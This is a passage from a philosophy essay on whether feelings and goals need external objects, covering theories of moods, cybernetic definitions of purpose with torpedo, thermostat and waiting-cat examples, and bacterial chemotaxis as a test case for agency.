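Tye (1995) proposed that moods represent departures from the body's normal balance. On this view, the man's dread would be about his racing heart and tense muscles, or about whatever chemical changes underlie them. Mendelovici has two objections to accounts of this kind. First, awareness of bodily arousal alone seems too coarse to distinguish anger from euphoria. When Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with epinephrine (adrenaline) in a 1962 experiment, the same arousal went with anger in some conditions and euphoria in others. Second, she asks us to imagine seeing a dog and a raccoon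 side by side while fearing only the dog, and then fearing only the raccoon. The two experiences could involve the same bodily state but would still feel different.

The raccoon example does not count against Tye's account of the anxious man, because the man's dread is not directed at anything in particular around him. The first objection still applies to the account, which would need a more detailed description of the body to answer it.

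#### Scariness with nothing scary

Mendelovici's own theory starts from emotions that have objects. When we fear a dog, we experience it as scary as well as brown and noisy. She takes scariness to be a special kind of property that our emotions represent things as having, although nothing actually has it. She argues that it is not an ordinary physical property, because scary dogs and scary economies have no suitable physical property in common.

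She suggests that in a mood we represent such a property without attaching it to anything, a bit like thinking of the colour blue without thinking of anything as blue. On this view, the man's experience represents scariness without representing any particular thing as scary, which is a good description of being anxious about nothing in particular. The theory also easily explains how his dread could turn into worry about an unpaid bill, since he would only have to start representing the bill as scary.

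Bordini objects that introspection does not support this account and may even count against it. Mendelovici concedes that intentionalism about moods lacks some of the direct support that intentionalism about other states has. In *Intentionalism about Moods* (2018), she argues that the reasons for accepting intentionalism about those other states indirectly support her view. This gives people who already accept intentionalism a reason to adopt her view, but others may reasonably prefer Searle's simpler answer.

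Whether the man's dread has an intentional object on Mendelovici's theory depends partly on how we define the term. It does if a state can be about an unattached property, but not if the property has to seem to belong to something. Either way, his dread doesn't meet the externality requirement, because nothing outside him is scary in her sense and the dread doesn't pick out anything else.

### Heidegger and Kenny on what anxiety concerns

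Martin Heidegger gave a different account in *Being and Time* (1927). He says fear is always of some particular thing in the world that threatens us from somewhere, such as an approaching storm. In anxiety the threat comes from no particular thing or place, and afterwards people say that "it was really nothing". Heidegger thinks they are right in a sense, because no thing within the world made them anxious. On his account, the tools, people and plans that usually matter to us lose their significance during anxiety, and being in a world at all makes us anxious.

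Heidegger uses "world" to mean the network of purposes in which a person already lives, not the sum of all the things around us, so his view differs from the view that moods are about the whole world. He also rejects the division between a subject and external objects, so his account should not be counted as support for the externality requirement. If his description of anxiety is correct, though, it gives some support to the version of the requirement that applies to whole beings, because things can lose their significance only for someone to whom they have already mattered. But the anxiety he describes is rare, and the man with the thyroid problem may not be experiencing it.

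In *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), Anthony Kenny examined the restrictions on what the objects of emotions can be. A person can be afraid of almost anything, but only if he sees it as dangerous or bad in some way. He can feel remorse only for something he thinks he has done. If someone claims to feel remorse about the weather, we will assume either that he has misunderstood the word or that he believes he can control the weather. Kenny called such a restriction the formal object of an emotion, reviving a medieval term.

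Kenny thought that emotions, unlike sensations such as pain, must have objects. He says that on days when we are depressed for no reason and everything seems black, the objects of the depression are the things that seem black. By the same reasoning, the anxious man's dread would be about his job and his boiler as long as he has them in mind, but this does not supply an object if he has nothing in mind.

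A formal object is a description that the object of an emotion has to fit in the person's eyes, not a further thing that the person is related to. For fear, the description is "dangerous", and an imaginary tiger can fit it as well as a real one. The man's dread might have a formal object, in that it is a feeling of threat rather than loss, even though there is no particular thing, such as a tiger, that he dreads. This is close to Mendelovici's view without her claim about special properties. It also explains how we can tell anxiety from sadness when neither is about anything in particular.

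### Is the body outside?

Unlike nameless anxiety, a toothache and a pang of hunger can plausibly have real objects, such as a rotten tooth or an empty stomach. But the tooth and the stomach are parts of the person who has the feeling. Like the thirsty woman's dry throat, they are external only if we draw the boundary around the mind or brain rather than the body.

One can argue that the subject is the brain and that a tooth is external to it, since nerves carry signals from a tooth much as they carry signals from the eyes. The brain can be misled by both, as the girl with the missing hand shows. But her case shows only that she could feel pain after losing part of her body, not that the part had never belonged to the subject. It is also natural to think that a person with toothache is suffering from something wrong with *her*. Massin's point about distance suggests that we do not experience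 our aching teeth as things we encounter.

If we draw the boundary at the brain, an empty stomach counts as an external object. Any hungry animal is then related to an external object, even when it is isolated from everything beyond its skin, so the externality requirement is less useful as a test. If we draw the boundary at the body instead, isolation can make a difference, but the objects of hunger and toothache become internal. The requirement is then false as a claim about every feeling, even before we consider moods or phantom limbs.

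That leaves the version about whole beings, on which a creature must have had some wants with external objects before it can have any without them. A newborn's first hunger seems to be a problem for this version, because she has not yet encountered food. A defender could use Hamilton's distinction to reply that she feels hungry but does not yet want anything. Yet if something brushes her cheek, she turns towards it and tries to suck. These movements are suited to finding milk, although that alone does not show that she wants it.

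## The target-seeking torpedo and the cat at an empty mousehole

A hungry newborn turns her head in a way suited to finding milk, whether or not she wants any. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow proposed a definition of purpose that avoids the question of what she wants. They looked only at how a thing's behaviour relates to its surroundings and ignored its internal organisation. Their short paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

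"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purpose in terms of an external object. It calls behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the behaving thing reaches a "definite correlation" in time or space with "another object or event". A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship has a purpose in this sense, and the final condition is hitting the ship. The paper also requires that the goal send signals to whatever is pursuing it. It therefore accepts a form of the externality requirement and a form of the causal requirement, for machines as well as animals.

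### Clocks, guns and torpedoes

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts any outwardly detectable change in a thing's relation to its surroundings as behaviour, then narrows this broad class. Active behaviour draws on the thing's own energy, so a thrown stone and a bird soaring on air currents are both passive. Active behaviour is either random or purposeful. Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback from the goal, and some of that is predictive. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes what the paper calls second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

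They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they keep the concept of purpose because they think purpose in voluntary action is a physiological fact. When someone lifts a glass of water to her mouth, she chooses to drink but doesn't choose which muscles to contract or in what order.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" denies that all machines are purposeful. A clock's makers had a purpose, and its movement is orderly, but its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. A gun may serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. The torpedo is different because pursuing a target is part of how it works, so it turns when the ship turns.

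### Signals from the goal

The torpedo works by negative feedback, which means that its behaviour depends on how far it currently is from its goal, and that the resulting signals reduce the error. Suppose a machine steers towards a moving lamp. If it drifts to the left, the light now reaches it from the right, and this makes it turn right until the lamp is straight ahead again. (In positive feedback, by contrast, part of the output adds to the input, as in some electrical amplifiers.)

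Feedback can also go wrong. If the machine turns too far each time, it swings in ever larger arcs and misses the lamp. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare such a machine to patients with disease of the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Such a patient may seem normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand shakes more and more as the glass nears his mouth, and the water spills. He fails to reach his goal, but the glass and his mouth exist, and he receives signals from them throughout.

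A striking snake can't adjust if the frog jumps, because the strike is probably over before nerve impulses could travel from the snake's eyes to its brain and on to its muscles. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although it also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two claims are roughly consistent because the paper only requires signals from the goal "at some time", and the sight of the frog triggers the strike.

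Another of their examples is harder to make sense of. Someone has set a machine to hit a lamp, but the machine is insensitive to light, so no signal from the lamp reaches it. Presumably the person who aimed it could see the lamp, but that makes the machine look like the gun, which they said had no purpose of its own. If the machine does have a purpose of its own, then purpose doesn't require signals from the goal.

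The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought that feedback was not essential to goal-directedness. He held that an internal programme starts a process and makes it goal-directed, while feedback makes it more precise (Okasha, 2022, *Goal Attributions in Biology*). Mayr's view fits the snake better than the 1943 account does.

The signal may also come from the wrong thing. If a torpedo steers by sound, the ship's crew can divert it by towing a noisemaker. The torpedo then receives signals from an existing object and reaches it, so on the 1943 definition its goal seems to be the noisemaker, but an engineer would say it missed. As a natural example, Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water each day in response to light. They probably benefit from something that varies with the light level, such as avoiding predators.

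### Taylor's objections

The American philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definition seven years later in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He points out that a motionless object "behaves" on this definition if the things around it are moving. He also objects that the original paper never explains "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and almost everything ends up in some relationship to something. For example, a runaway lawnmower that drives into a pond has used its own energy to reach a definite position relative to the pond.

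The authors can say that we wouldn't interpret the lawnmower as directed to the pond. But Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. When a torpedo hits a ship, it makes a loud noise, destroys itself and sinks the ship. We call sinking the ship its goal, perhaps only because we know why navies buy torpedoes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to the original paper in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports one of their points, that a weapon might be organised so that it kills innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. This seems a good reply to part of Taylor's criticism. If a faulty torpedo turns round and follows the ship that fired it through every manoeuvre, the crew can tell what it is directed at, even though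 they did not intend it. But this only shows that the torpedo is directed at that ship rather than another, not why sinking the ship is the goal and making a noise is not.

In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted another of their complaints, that he had not said what he took purpose to be. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful when a desire and a belief cause it. He used both words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also pointed out that a person doesn't have to watch his own behaviour to find out what his purpose is.

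Taylor added that the cybernetic idea was not new, because the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a nearly identical one in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry's own view was closer to Taylor's. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, he provisionally defined purpose in terms of an action's agreement with what the agent expects.

Taylor's account works well for people, but it can't help us decide which beings have desires, because it already uses the concept of desire. The 1943 definition was attractive because one could apply it to a snake or a torpedo without first settling that question.

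### The missing mouse

Israel Scheffler, another American philosopher, found a problem that does not depend on how we interpret machines. In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), he describes a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. The cat is plainly waiting for a mouse, but there is no mouse for it to reach a definite correlation with or receive signals from.

A defender of the definition might count the smell of mice at the hole as a signal, but the smell comes from a mouse that has left and may be dead, and the cat isn't waiting for that mouse in particular. Like the person who wants any sloop, it would settle for any mouse. If the hole were the goal, the cat would already have reached it, and we would need some other explanation of why it stays alert and keeps watching the opening.

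The cat at the empty hole crouches as it would if a mouse were asleep at the far end, too far away to see, hear or smell. Another option is to deny that the cat's behaviour is purposeful when the hole is empty, but then whether its waiting has a purpose would depend on something that makes no difference to the cat.

The same thing can happen to a torpedo built to circle until it picks up the sound of a ship. If someone fires it into an empty stretch of sea, it searches just as it would if a ship were slightly out of range. If the authors call the torpedo purposeful because of its mechanism, it should still be purposeful when the sea is empty.

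The 1943 paper can account for the patient whose shaking hand fails to reach an object that is there, because it requires only that we can interpret behaviour as directed to a goal, not that the behaviour succeeds. It has no obvious way to account for the cat and the circling torpedo, because the object they seek is absent.

### A state in place of an object

The simplest repair is to say that the cat's goal is a state of affairs, catching a mouse, rather than the mouse itself. Most goals are states of affairs that haven't yet come about. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) already moves towards this view near the end, where it describes the error that controls behaviour as the difference between the system's present state and the final state that we interpret as its purpose.

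This repair changes which signals the system needs. It needs information about how things are now, not a signal from the goal. When a room is at 15 °C and its thermostat is set to 20 °C, the thermostat responds to the current temperature. It gets no signal from the room's being at 20 °C, because the room isn't at 20 °C. Likewise, the cat gets plenty of information about the quiet hole.

It also removes the need for an external object. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes a standard biological example, the system that keeps the water content of mammals' blood at about 90%. If the water content rises, the kidneys take water out of the blood faster, and if it falls, the muscles release more water into the blood. The goal is a condition of the animal's own blood, so it is internal if we draw the boundary at the body. "Correlation with another object" described torpedoes well,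 but it does not describe goal-directed systems in general.

Scheffler identified a further problem, which he called the difficulty of multiple goals. If nothing ever comes out of the hole, the cat's crouching fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird. We can infer a system's goal from the result if the system reaches it, but otherwise its behaviour is compatible with any number of goals.

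Andrew Woodfield and others suggested looking at what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. It would have chased the mouse, and kept chasing when the mouse dodged. That is true even if no mouse ever comes. But the cat would probably have chased a bird as well, so we need a test that distinguishes mice from birds. We could ask what would make the cat stop waiting. If it saw someone block the hole, it would presumably leave, even in a garden full of birds.

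Tugby doubts that goal-directedness can be defined by what a system would do without the definition being circular or trivial. He compares this with defining a glass's fragility by what would happen if someone dropped it. Such definitions have trouble with cases where the test itself interferes with the result. A timid cat, for example, might wait for hours and then run away when a mouse came out. Tugby considers the possibility that goal-directedness is a real power of certain systems, which shows in what they would do but is not the same as any list of such facts. What a system would do may still be our best evidence about its goal.

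### A goal inside the system

Taylor's appeal to desires suggests a different repair, which is to locate the goal inside the cat. According to Okasha, Woodfield thought our core concept of a goal involves wanting something, and that we extend this concept to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. In 1979, Frederick Adams offered a more mechanical version, in which a goal-directed system contains a state that represents the goal, receives information about the actual situation, and acts to reduce the difference between the two.

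*The Things We Do* gives the example of a cruise control system. The driver sets the speed at 100 km/h, and the controller holds a signal for that speed, which it compares with the car's measured speed. The signal is there even when the car is climbing a steep hill at 80 km/h. Similarly, something in the cat could represent catching a mouse, whether or not there are any mice nearby. On this account, the cat's waiting has an intentional object but no external one, so it meets the directedness requirement but not the externality requirement.

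The American philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that Woodfield's view leaves out too much. A tadpole's development into a frog seemed goal-directed to him, but the genetic material that controls it is not much like a desire. Okasha thinks Nagel's objection is strong, though he adds that Woodfield may still be right that there is something anthropomorphic about attributing goals in biology. One could also deny that the tadpole's growth has a goal, which would make very little difference to an inquiry into willing.

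A more serious problem is saying what makes an inner state a representation. Suppose someone fits a thermostat's dial slightly crooked, so that the room stays at 18 °C when the dial points to 20. If the inner state represents whatever temperature the system maintains, the thermostat's goal is 18 °C and it is working perfectly. If the state represents 20 °C, this seems to be only because people put the numbers on the dial.

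Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, explains why this is hard to avoid. A representation has to be able to misrepresent, and many philosophers account for this by saying it has a function it sometimes fails to perform. But Nagel and others explain functions as contributions to goals. Combining these views with an account of goals in terms of representations is circular.

The usual solution is to explain functions by natural selection. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, held that cats have curved claws for catching mice because catching mice helped to breed cats with such claws. If we say the same about whatever goes on in the cat's brain as it waits, the cat's goal concerns mice because its ancestors caught some. This brings back the causal requirement on its formative reading, although the outside world did most of the shaping before the cat was born. But the requirement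 comes from this theory of representation, not from the idea of a goal itself.

### Matching the response to the weather

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff tried to define goal-directedness without appealing to signals from the goal or to representations. As Okasha reports, he wanted an account that would cover people, living things without intentions, and machines. His central idea was directive correlation, in which a variable outside the system affects both a disturbance that threatens the goal and the system's response to it. The two are directively correlated if they match across a range of the variable's values and only matching pairs lead to the goal.

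Take a house that loses 0.2 kW of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and that is to stay at 20 °C. A thermometer on the outside wall controls the heater. The heater has to replace exactly the heat that the house loses:

heater output in kW = 0.2 × (20 − outside temperature)

At 5 °C outside, the difference is 15 degrees, so the heater must give 3 kW. At −5 °C the difference is 25 degrees, and it must give 5 kW. The outside temperature thus determines both how much heat the house loses (the disturbance) and how much the heater supplies (the response). With the wrong pairing, the house settles at the wrong temperature:

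| Heater output | 5 °C outside | −5 °C outside |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kW | House settles at 20 °C | House settles at 10 °C |
| 5 kW | House settles at 30 °C | House settles at 20 °C |

This heater gets no signals from its goal, because it receives no information about the temperature of the rooms. Sommerhoff still counts it as goal-directed, so directive correlation is broader than negative feedback. The heater is less reliable than one with feedback, which can correct for disturbances that nobody anticipated. If someone leaves a window open and the house now loses 0.3 kW per degree, then at 5 °C outside the heater still gives 3 kW, and the house cools to 15 °C. A thermostat in the living room would respond to the cooling by raising the output to 4.5 kW.

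Directive correlation also fits the waiting cat. The cat would spring left if a mouse came out to the left, and right if it came out to the right. The mouse's path would determine both where the cat had to go and where it went. This can be true when there is no mouse, because it concerns what would happen if one came out.

### When the weather does not change

Now suppose the temperature outside stays at exactly 5 °C for a month. The heater gives 3 kW the whole time and the house stays at 20 °C. Next door is an identical house where the heater has no thermometer and has jammed at 3 kW. That house also stays at 20 °C. Nobody could tell the two houses apart from a record of the month's temperatures and heating.

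Only the first heater is organised to keep its house at 20 °C. If the temperature outside fell to −5 °C, it would give 5 kW, whereas the jammed heater would still give 3 kW and its house would cool to 10 °C. During the month of steady weather, the two houses differ only in their wiring and in how that wiring would make them respond if conditions changed.

This example counts against the triggering reading of the causal requirement, because the system in the first house is still goal-directed even though no change outside sets anything off. The steady cold does affect the heater, which gives 3 kW because it is 5 °C outside. But a steady temperature is not a change, and we can tell that the heater depends on it because its output would differ in other weather.

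The formative reading also fails, because the system might be new and never have been exposed to any temperature but 5 °C. Someone must have set it to 20 °C, but nothing in Sommerhoff's definition depends on this. Tugby says that theories of this kind treat goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property, which a system could arguably have even if it arose by accident. Only the counterfactual reading remains, and the first house satisfies it all month.

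Whether a system has an external trigger can also depend on where we draw its boundary. Many heaters can only switch on and off. A 6 kW one would run half the time at 5 °C outside and five-sixths of the time at −5 °C. If an indoor thermostat controls it, a slight fall in room temperature switches the heater on, even in steady weather. That fall is an external trigger if we treat the thermostat as the system, but not if we treat the whole house as the system, because the air in the room is part of the house. The house's heating then switches on and off without any change outside the house.

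### Plasticity and persistence

The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite (1953) and Nagel (1961) looked for tests based on observation and experiment. Tugby sets out the two main ones. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, and so stays on course for the outcome. A torpedo is plastic if it can reach a ship from any side, and persistent if it corrects for a current that pushes it off course.

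Braithwaite's account relies mainly on plasticity and on our having seen similar behaviour reach the outcome under various conditions. This makes his test easy to apply, but the test gives us no basis for judging a system that rarely or never succeeds. Nagel also asks how the system responds to disturbances. To find out, we may have to interfere with it, for example by holding ice against the thermometer on the outside wall.

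The house with the jammed heater shows that passing both tests is not enough. Suppose it is still 5 °C outside and a party has warmed the house to 25 °C. The house now loses 4 kW and gains only 3 kW, so it cools. If the owners air it down to 15 °C, it loses 2 kW and gains 3 kW, so it warms. It returns to 20 °C from any starting temperature, and does so again after each such disturbance, although its heater never responds to anything.

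Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. His simplest example is a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom from wherever one pushes it. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the response be independent apart from the connection the system itself creates. If we disconnect the outdoor thermometer, any heater output can go with any weather, so the control system creates the match between them. In the house next door, the heat loss changes with the indoor temperature because of the way heat flows, without any control system.

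Bedau replies that the bowl passes this test too. If someone slices off its sides, nothing pushes the marble back, so the marble's return also depends on how the system is put together. He also describes more complicated pendulums, including one on a rubber band, one hanging from a balloon and one above a magnet. Each satisfies some proposed extra condition, but none seems to have a goal. The heating system is a clearer case than the bowl, because we can disconnect its thermometer and leave the house and the heater as they were. But it is hard to turn this difference into a condition that no elaborate pendulum could satisfy.

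Bedau proposes that the marble lacks a goal because its return is of no value to anything. If the marble and bowl were an organ that helped an animal keep its balance, the marble would move the same way, but it would be part of a goal-directed system. By this standard, the heating in an occupied house has a goal because it benefits the people who live there. If they move out and leave it on, it benefits nobody, though it still adjusts to the weather just as well. It seems odd to say that the heating has then stopped being goal-directed. More plausibly, the residents had the goal and the heating served it.

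Other critics have complained that cybernetics leaves out whoever has the goal. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it, and Hans Jonas objected that a feedback machine does not itself care whether it succeeds. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe goals as temporary attractors, meaning states that a system tends towards for a time. But the bottom of a bowl is also an attractor for a marble, so they need a further condition to distinguish goals from other attractors, and they base it on the way a living thing maintains itself.

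Bedau likewise holds that things can be good only for something with interests of its own. Water is good for a plant even if nobody cares about the plant, and even though the plant presumably has no attitudes. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but Bedau denies that the water is good for it. A torpedo seems to be like the whirlpool, because hitting the ship does not make the torpedo better off.

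## The bacterium in a food gradient

A bacterium that swims into sugar can live on it and divide, whereas a torpedo gains nothing from hitting a ship. *Escherichia coli*, a rod-shaped gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, finds sugar without a brain or nerves, and biologists understand the mechanism in unusual detail. It also responds constantly to its surroundings, so it is a good case for asking whether such responses are enough for a genuine goal.

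### Runs and tumbles

An *E. coli* cell swims by rotating several long filaments. When the motors at their bases all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line. Biologists call this movement a run. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot before setting off in a new direction.

In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured this movement with a microscope that followed single cells in three dimensions. In a uniform liquid, the average run lasted 0.86 seconds and the average tumble 0.14 seconds. The cells swam at about 14 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second, and their direction changed by an average of 68 degrees from one run to the next.

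Each tumble leaves the cell pointing in a more or less random direction, so it can't steer towards food, but a gradient changes how long its runs last. Berg and Brown found that runs up a gradient of an attractive chemical were longer than usual, while runs down it were about as long as in a uniform liquid. This difference is enough to bring the cell closer to food. Suppose that a cell can only swim up or down the gradient, and that its runs last 1.5 seconds going up and 0.9 seconds going down. One run of each kind, with two tumbles, takes about 2.7 seconds and brings the cell 14 × (1.5 − 0.9) = 8.4 micrometres closer to the food. On average, it approaches the food at about 3 micrometres per second, even though it spends a third of its time swimming away from it.

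Also in 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria respond to changes in concentration over time. They rapidly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a liquid with more attractant. The concentration was then the same in every direction, but for a while the cells swam without tumbling, as they would when climbing a gradient. In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg worked out the timescale for *E. coli* by giving cells brief pulses of attractant. A cell's chance of tumbling depends on the difference between the concentration over the past second and that over the three seconds before.

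The cell's memory is chemical. Its receptors activate an enzyme that makes tumbling more likely. When an attractant reaches the receptors, the enzyme becomes less active and the run continues. Meanwhile, other enzymes slowly attach methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, to the receptors, and this brings the tumbling rate back to normal. Because the number of tags lags behind the concentration, it records the concentration from a few seconds ago.

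The triggering reading of the causal requirement fits this behavior badly, even though the behavior seems to meet the requirement. In a steady gradient, the concentration at the cell's surface changes only because the cell is moving. Cells also run and tumble about once a second in a uniform liquid, so the sugar only delays the next tumble and does not start the swimming.

The counterfactual reading fits much better, because the cell would have tumbled sooner if it had been swimming down the gradient. But a heater with an outdoor thermometer fits that reading too, and nobody thinks the heater has a goal of its own. If the bacterium does have one, its relation with its surroundings must involve something more.

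### What a bacterium can lose

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought the difference was that an organism has something at stake. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), he accused Wiener and his colleagues of confusing serving a purpose with having one. Nahas illustrates the distinction with a knife, which gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, whereas an organism's own activity seems to direct it towards growth and survival. Jonas accepted that a target-seeking torpedo has parts corresponding to an animal's senses and muscles, but he thought an animal's senses and muscles work together because the animal needs something.

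Jonas based this on metabolism. A machine exists whether it is running or switched off. An organism constantly breaks down and replaces the matter it is made of, and it stops existing if this process stops. The new matter has to come from outside, so the bacterium depends on its surroundings to exist, while the torpedo depends on them only to hit its target.

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas added that desire sustains an animal while it pursues food it has not yet reached. A plant is usually in direct contact with what feeds it, but an animal's food is some distance away. On this view, it is unsurprising that a cat can wait for a mouse that isn't there, because the object of a desire is normally out of reach. Jonas still held that an animal lives in a world where such things can be found, so his view supports the externality requirement for whole beings but not for every want. A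 bacterium falls between his plant and his animal, since it is already touching some sugar as it swims towards more.

Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines is too sharp. Laboratories routinely store *E. coli* at −80 °C for years, then thaw it and grow it again. A frozen cell exchanges almost nothing with its surroundings but still exists, much like a switched-off machine. Jonas could say that a frozen cell has no goals until it thaws. That seems right, but then the cell's goals depend on its being active, and a machine can be active too. He would have to rely on the weaker point that a thawed cell dies if it finds no food, whereas a robot with a flat battery can sit on a shelf until someone recharges it.

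The fact that the cell will die without sugar also doesn't establish that this matters *to the cell*. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas thought the reality of purpose is grounded in phenomenology, the study of experience from the inside, and not in scientific explanations. We know what it is like to be hungry, and Jonas thought this lets us recognise need in other living things. But the analogy weakens as the organism becomes less like us, and with a bacterium it rests on little more than metabolism.

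### An agent as the source of its activity

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, tried to turn ideas like Jonas's into a definition that scientists could apply. They belong to the enactive tradition, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adjusts its own coupling with its surroundings and so helps to sustain itself. They call the definition's three conditions individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

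Individuality means a system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on without end. A bacterium avoids this regress because it makes its own membrane, which keeps in the chemicals that produce the membrane.

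Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that everything exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, so this coupling alone can't be enough. They prefer to say that an agent modulates its coupling from within, as a bacterium does when it stops tumbling and swims on, or a gliding bird does when it tilts a wing. They also consider defining the agent as whatever supplies the energy, which works for the swimming bacterium but not for the bird, since the wind carries it and it moves its wings only slightly. Another option is to test statistically whether changes inside the system come before changes in its relation to its surroundings, but such methods usually assume fairly simple and stable behavior, which living things often don't show.

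Normativity means the activity can go well or badly by a standard that applies to the system itself. A Parkinson's tremor comes from inside the body and changes how the hand meets the world, but the patient isn't doing it. A bacterium's swimming can succeed or fail because it may or may not help keep the cell alive. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, says that in autonomous systems far from equilibrium, goals take the place of equilibria. This would explain why a marble achieves nothing by reaching equilibrium at the bottom of a bowl, whereas a cell has to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings to remain alive.

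The bacterium seems to be an ideal example, except that it can also swim towards sugars it cannot use. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent acts as a whole and is not driven by a local mechanism working in isolation. In *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* mutants that could not metabolise the sugar galactose still swam towards it. Normal cells also swam towards fucose, a chemical relative of galactose that they could not use. The sensing system thus works in much the same way whether or not it benefits the rest of the cell, which makes it look rather like a local mechanism.

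Other evidence supports the enactive account. Igor Zhulin and colleagues reported in 1997 that *E. coli* swims towards glycerol because glycerol affects the cell's energy supply, so the response depends on the cell's ability to use it. In 2010, Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo built a computer model of such behaviour, in which a simulated cell's movements depend on how well its metabolism is working. If the enactive definition requires this closer link between metabolism and behaviour, *E. coli* satisfies it more clearly when swimming towards glycerol than towards galactose. It would be strange if the cell were an agent in only one of these cases, so it is probably better to apply the definition to the whole organism than to each of its movements.

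None of this requires the bacterium to be conscious. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also treat the bacterium as a basic agent and hold that such agency can exist without awareness. Someone who thinks genuine goals require consciousness will deny that the bacterium has one, even if it fully meets the enactive conditions.

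### Direction from outside

The philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea take nearly the opposite view. In *An externalist teleology* (2021), they argue that a goal-directed thing always gets its direction from outside. They trace the mistake of looking for an inner source back to Aristotle, who held that artefacts get their direction from outside but natural things have an inner source of motion and rest. In their account, a larger structure, which they call a field, surrounds the goal-directed thing and guides it. For the bacterium, the field is the chemical gradient. For a young sunflower that turns with the sun, the field is the sunlight, and the plant stops its daily movement if it grows in a greenhouse under a fixed lamp.

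Babcock and McShea distinguish mechanism from guidance. The sunflower needs its genes and growing cells to turn, but they don't contain the information about where the sun is. Mayr had put the guidance inside the organism. According to Okasha, he thought that a bacterium swimming towards more oxygen has a goal because its genetic programme encodes one. Babcock and McShea reply that genes contain no map of what they supposedly guide, and that a system with every movement programmed in advance would be very fragile. A self-driving car with no map or satellite navigation would need separate instructions for every possible journey.

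A field explains both plasticity and persistence because it is present wherever the system goes. This kind of guidance also leaves room for error. *Teleology*, McShea's summary of his theory on a Duke University page, describes a delicate balance between direction from above and freedom, since a thing that never strayed would never need to correct its course. This fits *E. coli* well, since its tumbles send it the wrong way about as often as the right way. McShea also points out that natural selection explains where the bacterium's equipment came from but does not direct the bacterium while it swims.

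In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) had already claimed that food-seeking organisms, thermostats, embryos and human beings with goals all have this structure of something moving within a larger whole. McShea's *Machine wanting* (2013) extends the idea to wants. It argues that a want is a physical thing or event, not a proposition, so pure logic can never have a want as its conclusion. A purely logical being that saw a bear charging at it could work out that the bear would eat it, but would not care. McShea infers that a machine that only did logic would never want anything. He suggests that in people, whatever produces behaviour sits inside a larger neural field, and that this field is the want. A computer might be able to simulate such a field, although he thinks a physical field may work better and may require new hardware.

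The argument from logic shows less than McShea needs. A thermostat's wiring doesn't follow from pure logic either, so knowing that wants are physical isn't enough to identify which physical things are wants. The neural field is a hypothesis, and Babcock and McShea admit that neuroscientists know little about how wanting produces action.

Their use of "external" matters more for the externality requirement, because a field has to be outside the thing it guides but need not be outside the organism. In an embryo, the fields that guide cells are mostly inside the embryo. In a person, the intention to buy bread is a field outside her conscious thoughts, and it keeps drawing them back to the bakery when they wander to her car keys. The boundary here encloses only part of her mind, and on this view a person could want something without being related to anything outside her body.

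Babcock and McShea do connect embryos to the outside world, saying that natural selection shaped the fields inside them. But that is formative dependence, whereas the sugar gradient guides the bacterium now. At most, they show that every goal-directed system depends on something larger than the part being guided, and that this larger thing either lies outside the organism or was shaped by something outside it.

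### Which side does the guiding?

In both the enactive and field accounts, the bacterium must be coupled to its surroundings, but the accounts differ on the source of its goal-directed behaviour. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the cell must be the source of the interaction, while Babcock and McShea say that the gradient directs the cell's behaviour.

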